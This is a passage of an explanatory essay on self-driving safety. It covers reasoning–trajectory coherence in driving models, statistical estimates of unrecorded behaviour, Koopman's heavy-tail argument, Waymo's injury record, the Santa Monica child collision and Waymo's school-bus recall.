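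Each model had to generate a description of the situation, a written account of how the car would steer and change speed, and then a planned path for the next five seconds. The researchers divided the five seconds into two parts, each with a written steering action and a written acceleration action, for a total of four per scenario. A small language model sorted the written actions into categories, and fixed rules did the same for the planned path. The researchers called a scenario fully coherent only if all four written actions matched the path.

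They also scored each path out of 10 by comparing it with several reference paths. A path like an expert's could score 10, one with the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed could score 7, and a reasonable one that ignored the instruction could score 4. A path that left the road scored 1, and one that crashed scored 0. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Type | Fully coherent scenarios | Average path score |
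|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | Driving, with reasoning | 14% | 5.06 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Driving, with reasoning | 16% | 4.69 |
| OneVL | Driving, with reasoning | 39% | 3.91 |
| AutoVLA | Driving, with reasoning | 29% | 3.13 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | Robotics, with reasoning | 50% | 3.65 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General-purpose | 33% | 4.18 |
| DMAD | Driving, no reasoning | Not applicable | 3.52 |
| UniAD | Driving, no reasoning | Not applicable | 3.29 |

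Across all ten reasoning models, the written reasoning and the planned path disagreed on at least one action in 50% to 97% of scenarios. This measure is strict. Alpamayo 2's reasoning and path matched on 56% of individual actions, and some of the mismatches may have been small differences in speed. But the researchers also show an example in which a model writes that it will slow down for a closed lane, then plans to continue at the same speed.

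When a model's written actions disagreed with its planned path, the written actions were usually better. The researchers fed the written actions into a simple model of how a car moves, and for eight of the ten models, the resulting paths scored higher on average than the model's own. The exceptions were the two Alpamayo models, whose own paths were better. Hiding Alpamayo 2's reasoning from its trajectory decoder only changed its score from 5.06 to 5.10. Even when the researchers made the Alpamayo models write nonsense, most of their paths remained sensible.

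So an engineer who reads that Alpamayo 2 has noticed a jaywalker and intends to brake can't yet assume that it will. The model may still be using knowledge from its general training, because that knowledge could reach the decoder through the model's internal representation of the images instead of through the words. The results on nuReasoning fit this explanation, but neither experiment tests it directly.

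Wagner and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models handle rare situations better than ordinary end-to-end models. Three of the four driving models with reasoning did, but the fourth, AutoVLA, scored below both UniAD and DMAD. The models also differ in many other ways, including their driving data, so the comparison can't show how much the internet knowledge contributed. Even Alpamayo 2 had a median score of 3.5, the default for a path that doesn't closely match any of the references.

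This evidence doesn't show how such a model would treat a jaywalker. KITScenes LongTail has no scenario type for unusual pedestrian behaviour, and its other road users don't react to the planned path. The general-purpose models also received only one front-camera image, which can show a person in the road but not which way they are moving. A fairer test would take two copies of the same driving model, one with general training and one without, remove every mid-block crossing from the driving data of both, and compare how early each slows down for real jaywalkers.

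## How much danger lies in behaviour nobody has recorded

Supporters of these four approaches disagree about how much danger is left once a large fleet has driven for years. More driving and better searching will be enough if the behaviour the fleet has never recorded rarely hurts anyone. If that behaviour causes much of the danger, each extra mile reduces the danger too little, and vehicles have to be safe around things they have no example of. Nobody can count unrecorded behaviours directly, but statisticians can estimate how much a sample has missed.

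### What zero events can show

Suppose an event has probability $p$ in each trial, and $N$ independent trials pass without it. The chance of that is $(1-p)^N$. The largest $p$ that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing nothing satisfies

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

This is the rule of three, and it gives an upper limit with 95% confidence. In 2016, the research organisation RAND used this reasoning to calculate how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as American drivers. Those drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the answer was $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier cites the RAND paper as an argument that we will need measures besides side-by-side comparisons.

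By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly RAND's distance, but RAND's figure applies only if nobody dies. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) reports three fatal collisions involving Waymo vehicles by late August, none of them considered Waymo's fault. In two, a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind. In the third, a driver in Dallas hit a jaywalking man, and the impact threw him into the side of a Waymo.

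The Dallas death came after June, in a city outside Waymo's published comparison. If the other two count, the upper limit rises from 3 events to about 6.3, or 2.3 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the national rate. Leaving them out because Waymo didn't cause them would be unfair to human drivers, whose rate includes crashes they didn't cause. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to get a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

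The rule also applies to behaviour. If nobody has crossed in front of the fleet on stilts in 271.3 million miles, we can be 95% confident that it happens less than once every 90 million miles. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so it could still happen up to 35,000 times a year. This limit covers only a single behaviour chosen in advance, not the total for all the behaviours the fleet has never met, because there could be any number of them.

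### Estimating how much is new

The Good–Turing estimate addresses that total. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Sort every recorded event into types, then count the types that have turned up exactly once. If there are $n_1$ of these among $N$ events,

$$P(\text{next event is of a new type}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

Suppose a team sorts 10,000 crossings by type and finds 60 types with a single example each. The chance that the next crossing is of a new type is about $60/10{,}000 = 0.6\%$. This estimate treats a random one of the 10,000 crossings as if it hadn't happened yet. That crossing would look new only if no other crossing shared its type, which is true of 60 of them.

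A fleet recording 1,000 crossings a day could therefore expect about six unfamiliar ones tomorrow. They might all be harmless, because the estimate covers only how often new types appear. (WOD-E2E's 0.03% answers a different question again: how many miles contained something rare, whether or not it was new.)

Ecologists use similar estimates to work out how many species a survey has missed. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing as the same kind of problem, in which testers must extrapolate from the program behaviours they have observed to the ones they haven't.

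For a driving company, the trend would be more useful than any single figure. Suppose the team increases its recordings from 10,000 crossings to a million. If 60 types still have only one example each, the chance of a new type has fallen from 0.6% to 0.006%, and more driving is clearly working. If 3,000 types now have only one example each, the chance is 0.3%, so a hundred times as much driving has only halved it.

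The estimate's main weakness is that it depends on how a team sorts behaviours into types. A team that puts every mid-block crossing into one type will find very few types with a single example. But if it also separates crossings by clothing, weather and road shape, it may find that almost every one is unique, and the estimate will approach 100%. The types have to match differences that affect how the vehicle drives, and nobody knows all of those in advance.

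### When has a fleet met everything?

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) observe in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* that another type of scenario can always be found on a real road. To decide when to stop looking, they use the coupon collector's problem, in which someone buys packets that each contain a random coupon until they have the full set. Here, each type of scenario is a coupon and each recording is a packet.

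With $Q$ equally common types, the average number of recordings needed to meet all of them is

$$Q\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{Q}\right)$$

If there are 100 equally common types of behaviour, a team needs about 519 recordings on average to see every type, and finding the last missing type takes 100 of them on average. To be 95% sure of having all 100 types, the team needs about 750 recordings.

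Some scenario types are rarer than others, and the rarest largely determine how many recordings are needed to capture every type. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025), which follows Hauer and colleagues, accounts for unknown types by adding one imaginary type with frequency $p_{\text{new}}$ to the known ones. The researchers then calculate how many recordings would be needed to capture every type, including the imaginary one. They infer that a dataset of that size contains, with the chosen confidence, every type more common than $p_{\text{new}}$.

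If $p_{\text{new}}$ is one in 10,000, an engineer needs about 30,000 recordings to meet the imaginary type at least once with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. If there are 1,000 unknown types, each at that frequency, meeting all of them with the same confidence takes about 99,000 recordings. The engineer has to guess how many unknown types there are and how rare they are, which is close to what the method was supposed to find out.

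### What a new city does to these estimates

All three methods assume that each event is an independent draw from a mix that doesn't change. A thousand recordings of one street corner on school mornings provide much less information than a thousand independent draws. The Good–Turing and coupon-collector methods also need a person or software to recognise each new type. Uber's software would have left Elaine Herzberg out of any count of pedestrians.

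The mix of behaviours differs between cities, so an estimate made in some cities may not hold in another. Suppose a fleet drives 300 million miles in five cities without meeting a certain behaviour. The rule of three gives an upper limit of once per 100 million miles. If people in a sixth city do it once every 10,000 miles, the true rate there is 10,000 times the limit, even though the calculation was correct for the first five. The 0.6% from the Good–Turing example also applies only to the cities that supplied the crossings. Even a fleet that had recorded every behaviour in its original cities could meet new ones elsewhere.

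In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives examples of local habits that a fleet from elsewhere might not have encountered. They include families walking to worship on Friday evenings, students who get off a bus just before class and run across a busy road, and the "Pittsburgh Left".

Behaviour can also change in a city where the fleet already drives. If people learn that robotaxis reliably stop for them, some will step out in front of one when they would have waited for a human driver. Earlier recordings would then underestimate how often this happens. The possibility is plausible, since Waymo looked for cases of people acting unsafely because the vehicle was autonomous when it built WOD-E2E.

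### Koopman's heavy tail

Koopman (2018) argues in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, that fixing problems one at a time may barely reduce the danger even if every fix works. He compares two imaginary worlds. In both, a vehicle meets an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles. The first four rows of the table show his numbers or figures derived from them, and the last row applies the Good–Turing estimate to them.

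| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of the same kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds met in a billion miles | All 100, about ten times each | About 1,000, or 1% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing every kind met | With luck, no surprises left | 1.01 million miles |
| Chance that the next surprise in testing is of a new kind | Under 0.01% | 99% |

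The developers in both worlds meet about 1,000 surprises and work equally hard. In the second world, almost none of the surprises would ever happen again, so fixing them prevents almost no future failures. Koopman calls the second kind of distribution a heavy tail.

A real distribution probably mixes common and rare kinds of surprise. If half of the original danger came from 50 common kinds and half from 50,000 rare ones, a billion miles of testing would double the distance between surprises to about 2 million miles. The next billion would add only about 1%. Developers could easily expect the early progress to continue. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* similarly argues that self-driving projects can't rely on fixing each problem as it comes up once the easy ones are gone.

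Koopman's 2018 slide on the real world has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", so it treats the shape as a possibility. Koopman's summary, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), likewise concludes that a heavy tail "could" prevent developers from reaching acceptable safety by driving until something fails and then fixing it. The more recent essay is firmer. It compares training data to a million lottery tickets, which would probably not include a grand prize, and predicts that the industry won't solve the problem in the foreseeable future.

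A company could check which world it is in long before it had driven a billion miles. After 100 million miles, it would have met about 100 surprises in either case. In the first world, about 37 of them would be of a kind it had met only once, compared with nearly all 100 in the second. The check depends on sorting surprises into sensible kinds, but it would be better evidence than either side's intuition.

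The argument also depends on how many kinds of surprise each fix covers. Koopman assumes that fixing one kind does nothing for the other 99,999, but a system that learns to handle someone pushing a bicycle across the road might then cope with someone pushing a pram. If the 100,000 kinds came in families of ten, and one fix worked for a whole family, a billion miles of testing would raise the distance between surprises to 1.1 million miles. With families of 100, it would rise to 2.7 million. These improvements would be worthwhile but still far from solving the problem. People who favour broad pretraining or class-agnostic detection are in effect relying on the families being very large.

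Koopman argues that many surprises are combinations of ordinary things whose meaning depends on details. A person with a hand on a fixed stop sign may be waiting to cross, while a person holding a stop sign on a loose pole is probably a construction worker. In the second case, the vehicle has to stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. Training on either case alone might teach a model the wrong response to the other.

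Koopman overstates part of his case. His essay defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, then adds that any mistake the vehicle makes must be an edge case unless equipment failed. By that reasoning, missing data would explain even the errors caused by Uber's rule for discarding tracking history, which no amount of extra data would have corrected.

Koopman thinks robotaxi companies already rely on remote assistants to help with rare situations by advising a vehicle when its software is uncertain. This can work for a confusing road closure, but it can't help much when a pedestrian steps out, because the vehicle must first detect that it needs help and the assistant may then need tens of seconds to understand the scene.

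### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo uses its driving record to argue the opposite. It says its vehicles drive millions of miles a week and so regularly meet challenging situations, such as pedestrians appearing from behind parked cars. If the vehicles couldn't handle many of these, it reasons, their crash rates would not be so much lower than human drivers'.

Waymo's vehicles were in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian over 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have been in 93 such crashes over the same distance, which makes the reduction about 93%. That figure is very uncertain because it rests on only 7 crashes, but even the upper end of the 95% interval, about 14 crashes, would be a reduction of 84%. An earlier Waymo comparison, at 56.7 million miles, found a similar reduction of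 92%.

This is a strong reply to the heavy-tail argument because it doesn't depend on counting kinds of behaviour. The 7 crashes include any that happened because a pedestrian did something nobody had recorded, so unrecorded behaviour caused at most one crash per 39 million miles, compared with one per 2.9 million in Waymo's human benchmark.

But Waymo's comparison doesn't show that the tail is small. At Koopman's rate of one surprise per million miles, Waymo would have met about 270 by now, and most surprises injure nobody, so a fleet can have a low injury rate and still keep running into new problems. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The comparison leaves out freeways, so it may not capture such incidents.

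The comparison has other limits. Waymo did the analysis itself, although it publishes the data and based the method on peer-reviewed papers. The injury benchmark adjusts for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the 93 pedestrian crashes would become about 63, and Waymo's reduction would still be 89%. The human figures come from the same areas, but Waymo can't match them by time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the vehicles drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

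Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) describes an independent July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, possibly because crashes are not consistently classified as reportable to police. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* points out that IIHS examined about 80 million kilometres (50 million miles), so its results support Waymo's claims but don't verify the percentages for the full distance.

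The remaining disagreement is partly about what has to be proven. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, considers their safety advantage unproven. That view is hard to defend for pedestrian injuries in the cities where Waymo already operates, but reasonable for deaths and for places Waymo hasn't reached. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, regards a reduction in total harm as only the starting point for deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough.

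### The Santa Monica collision

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), gives the main facts. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign outside the school. The girl got out of the fifth, moved towards its front, and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV ahead. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked and hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

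Jaywalking children are scarce in public datasets, but Waymo's account of this collision doesn't point to a coverage gap. In a statement quoted by Blad (2026) in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, the company said that its system "immediately detected" the girl as she began to emerge, and that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 before contact. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's account confirms the 17 mph and the braking, but doesn't give the impact speed or the time of detection.

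If Waymo's account is right, perception worked. The car's speed beforehand then matters much more. When a car brakes at a constant rate over a fixed distance, the square of its speed falls by a fixed amount. Going from 17 to 6 mph, that amount is

$$17^2 - 6^2 = 253$$

A car travelling at 15 mph has a squared speed of only $15^2 = 225$ to lose, so the same braking from the same point would have stopped it before it reached her. This rough calculation relies on Waymo's figures and assumes she would have been in the same place, but it suggests that driving 2 mph slower could have prevented the collision.

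The collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph one. The car could have obeyed the lower limit and sped up after leaving the slower zone, though Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, argues that it was probably breaking that limit moments before the collision. Braking hard from 17 to 6 mph takes about 12 feet, which leaves up to 28 feet, enough for a car to go from 15 to 17 mph with gentle acceleration. The NTSB has not published the car's speed inside the slower zone.

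A legal speed could still have been too fast. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and a queue of cars outside a school in the morning is a good sign that a child may get out of one. Waymo compares its car with a human driver in the "same situation", which seems to mean approaching at the same speed. A careful human might already have been going more slowly, though many humans would have been going faster. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, William Riggs, an academic at the University of San Francisco, noted that Waymos obey the speed limit in school zones, unlike many people, and that a faster collision would have been much more severe.

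Missing data could have contributed less directly. If the planner learned from few examples of careful drivers passing a school at drop-off time, it may not have learned to slow down for a queue of parents' cars. Engineers could address this without more recordings by lowering the car's maximum speed near schools at those times. Waymo lists pedestrians emerging from behind parked cars among the situations its vehicles meet regularly.

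The federal investigation is also mainly about whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. NHTSA opened the preliminary evaluation on 28 January with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), and it covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. Investigators are also examining how Waymo's system is designed to behave near schools, whether it keeps to speed limits, and what it did after the impact.

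Neither agency has announced a conclusion. The NTSB's preliminary account, released on 3 March 2026, describes all aspects of the crash as under investigation and gives no probable cause. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report of 9 November in The Straits Times, mentions NHTSA's inquiry into the collision but gives no outcome.

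## Whether closing a known gap works: Waymo and stopped school buses

Developers who record, list or simulate missing behaviours all assume that they can close a gap once they know about it. Koopman grants this even in his heavy-tail argument. Waymo's trouble with stopped school buses is a good public test of the assumption, because a school district and two federal agencies kept checking after the company announced a repair.

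Children often cross the road around a stopped school bus, away from any crosswalk and hidden from some of the traffic. The bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign, and all 50 states require drivers to stop for these signals (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). A vehicle that drives past has to detect each child in time, as a Waymo in Santa Monica had to when a girl crossed from behind an SUV.

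### A rule against blocking buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October, after a media report. Its investigators reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, it had probably done this before.

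School officials soon reported more cases. Atlanta's public schools counted six between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 from the start of classes in August. The district could count them because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, as School Transportation News reported. In one case, a Waymo passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

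The district wrote to Waymo on 20 November, asking it to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off hours until it had fixed the problem. According to the district, Waymo refused. By then, the company had finished installing what it considered a fix.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the fault. The software had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. A Waymo would stop, or begin to stop, for a bus. The software would then classify the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on to clear the road while the stop arm was still out.

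The rule had been in the software for some time without causing this fault. The fault began with a release dated 20 August, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's own monitoring found the first known case, from 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed software that no longer prioritises clearing the road over staying stopped for a bus. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. It linked 12 citations to the fault and knew of no collisions.

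The fix was fast, but it addressed only one cause. Waymo said the car in the Atlanta incident had approached from an angle where the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible, according to a statement quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*. The schools' counts also start before mid-September, so some of those incidents may have happened before the fault appeared.

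### Violations after the fix

The table shows how Austin's count grew.

| Date | Event | Austin total |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | Waymo finishes installing the fix | Not reported |
| 20 November | District asks Waymo to stop driving at school hours | 19 |
| 1 December | Another citation | 20 |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall | Not reported |
| 19 December | A Waymo slows but doesn't stop as an adult and a child cross | 22 |
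| Mid-January 2026 | Violations on 12 and 14 January | 24 |

The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* describes the 19 December video and reports that children were visible in seven of the 22 recordings. Waymo replied that it had met with the district and that they had collected data together on "various light patterns and conditions". It also said its performance had improved materially since the update.

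The counts appear to show a modest improvement at best. Austin recorded 19 violations in about 13 weeks of school up to the letter, or 1.5 a week, and then five more in roughly five school weeks, allowing for holidays, or about one a week. Chance could easily produce a drop of that size. Waymo had also recently expanded its service area in Austin, as Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, so its cars may have been meeting more buses.

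On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles. A recall query examines whether a remedy was adequate and can lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the filing as saying that the agency had identified "a large number of reported incidents" and that "a majority" of them happened after 17 November 2025.

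The incidents that the schools made public can't account for that majority. Austin and Atlanta had reported 25 by 20 November, presumably nearly all from before the fix was complete. If NHTSA counted all 25, it must also have counted about as many later incidents, far more than the five that Austin had added by mid-January. The filing lists only eight citations from Austin, and the number Waymo reported is confidential.

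NHTSA's definition may explain some of the difference. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency asked for every case of a Waymo passing a bus that was preparing to load or unload, doing so, or just finishing. That covers more than the fault in the recall and may include cases a district would not cite.

### Separating the causes

A vehicle could pass a stopped school bus for at least four reasons. Its developers may have had too few examples of such buses. The software may have learned from some buses and lights but failed to recognise others. It may have recognised the signals and then followed a bad planning rule. Or a person advising the vehicle may have made a mistake.

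The record is clearest about the planning rule, although the account comes from Waymo. More recordings of school buses would not directly have changed which of two rules took priority, just as more data would not directly have changed Uber's rule for discarding tracking history. Data could still have played some part at Waymo. The recall report doesn't say how the new prediction method worked, but if it was learned from examples, and few of them showed a bus waiting for children, it might have misjudged when a bus was about to move.

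Human error explains the best-documented incident after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on the 12 January violation. A bus had stopped to pick up students in clear daylight, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo, coming the other way with nobody inside, was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

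The car initially responded correctly, so this incident is poor evidence that the software still ignored school buses. But the car did have to send a question to a remote worker. The software may have had low confidence about whether the bus's signals were active, which could point to a gap in its training data, or Waymo's design may have required a person to confirm before the car either waited or moved on. NHTSA had asked Waymo about this in December, including what criteria the software and the remote workers used to decide that a car could proceed.

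Evidence for the two data explanations is indirect. Waymo would have had little reason to collect data on light patterns in Austin if it thought the planning rule was the whole problem. The district's buses also vary. The bus on 12 January was a 2025 Thomas Built, and the one on 14 January was a 2023 International on a special-needs route. A system trained mostly on one arrangement of lights might well do worse on another. But Waymo may have collected the data as a precaution, and no public evidence shows that violations were more common with particular buses.

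The 19 December video can't settle the matter either, because a car that slows and keeps going could have missed the signals, or it could have detected them and decided to clear the road. Waymo's records could show which happened. NHTSA asked for video of each incident, the car's planned path, its predictions for nearby road users, and a short explanation of each decision. If the software missed the lights, more examples of buses might help. If it detected them correctly but planned badly, engineers should look at the planner first.

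In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman judges that the recall failed to fully address the problem and expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. That judgement is fair if the problem is Waymos passing stopped school buses, but the recall may have completely fixed the narrower fault that Waymo described in its recall report. Nothing public rules that out, because the 12 January incident is the only later one with a published cause.

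### Waymo's reply and the comparison with human drivers

Waymo has consistently said that its cars improved. In December 2025, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the updates had raised performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). He also cited the company's record on pedestrian injuries and said that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

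In November 2026, Waymo answered the recall query by saying it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March, The Straits Times reported. Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* adds that Waymo promised to answer NHTSA's questions. The company also welcomed further discussion of how recalls should work for driving software that changes over time.

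The claim about citations is Waymo's strongest evidence. By early November, there had been about 20 weeks of school since the end of March. At January's rate of roughly one violation a week in Austin, the chance of none in that time would be $e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion, so something must have changed.

A fall in citations would not necessarily mean the cars had become better at handling buses, since Waymo could have sent fewer cars past schools at busy times or changed the instructions to its remote workers. Citations also miss some violations, including the first known case of the fault that led to the recall.

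The comparison with human drivers is harder to assess. Waymo's record on pedestrian injuries isn't specific to school buses. Before deciding on the recall, the company's safety board reviewed how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the recall report doesn't include those rates.

Human drivers break this law too. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did. But a fair comparison needs the rate of illegal passing for both groups. Bus cameras photograph the drivers who pass illegally, but the district would also have to count the drivers who stopped.

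### How to tell whether a repair worked

The most useful missing figure is the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars encountered before and after the fix. NHTSA asked for this number for every vehicle, but no answer is public. Without it, "a majority" of incidents after the fix could mean either that the cars got better or that they got worse.

Let $s$ be the share of incidents that happened after the fix, and let $R$ be the number of encounters after the fix divided by the number before. The violation rate after the fix, divided by the rate before it, is

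$$\frac{s}{(1-s)\,R}$$

Suppose Waymos met twice as many stopped buses after the fix as before, so $R = 2$. If "a majority" of the incidents came after the fix, the violation rate could have fallen, stayed the same or risen. It fell by 39% if 55% of the incidents came afterwards, stayed about the same if 67% did, and rose to 4.5 times its earlier level if 90% did.

A ratio of 2 is plausible. Waymo had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, and at two million miles a week it would have reached roughly 135 million by the time of the fix. It had driven about another 135 million by June 2026, and the new school year then brought more buses. But miles are a rough substitute for encounters, which depend on how many cars are near schools when buses are running.

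Even a lower overall violation rate would not show which repair had worked, because Waymo changed its planning rule, made other improvements in the same release, and collected new data within a few months. To separate their effects, NHTSA would need the violations per encounter for each software version, sorted by whether the car missed the signals, planned badly or followed wrong advice. If violations caused by the planning rule stopped in November but missed signals continued until Waymo released a version trained on the Austin data, that would be fairly good evidence that the new examples had helped.

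A more direct test would be to hold back some bus models, light patterns and approach angles from the new data, then check whether the retrained system stops for those too. Success would suggest that it had learned something general about school buses. Replaying the original incidents, as Tesla does with old failures, can't show this. The test should also include the remote workers, or it would miss the mistake made on 12 January.

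Measuring rare violations takes many encounters. If cars passed one in every 1,000 stopped buses before the fix, by the rule of three it would take about 30,000 encounters without a violation to show a tenfold improvement. A few weeks of clean driving in one city might not provide enough encounters. Waymo declared its cars better than human drivers within a month of finishing the update.

Engineers would also have to repeat the test after later updates, since the original fault appeared when a change to prediction exposed an old rule. Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes is another reason for caution. The company began updating its software for construction zones on 16 June 2026, according to Waymo (2026). But it halted freeway driving in November after further incidents and issued another recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes,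 manual traffic control*.
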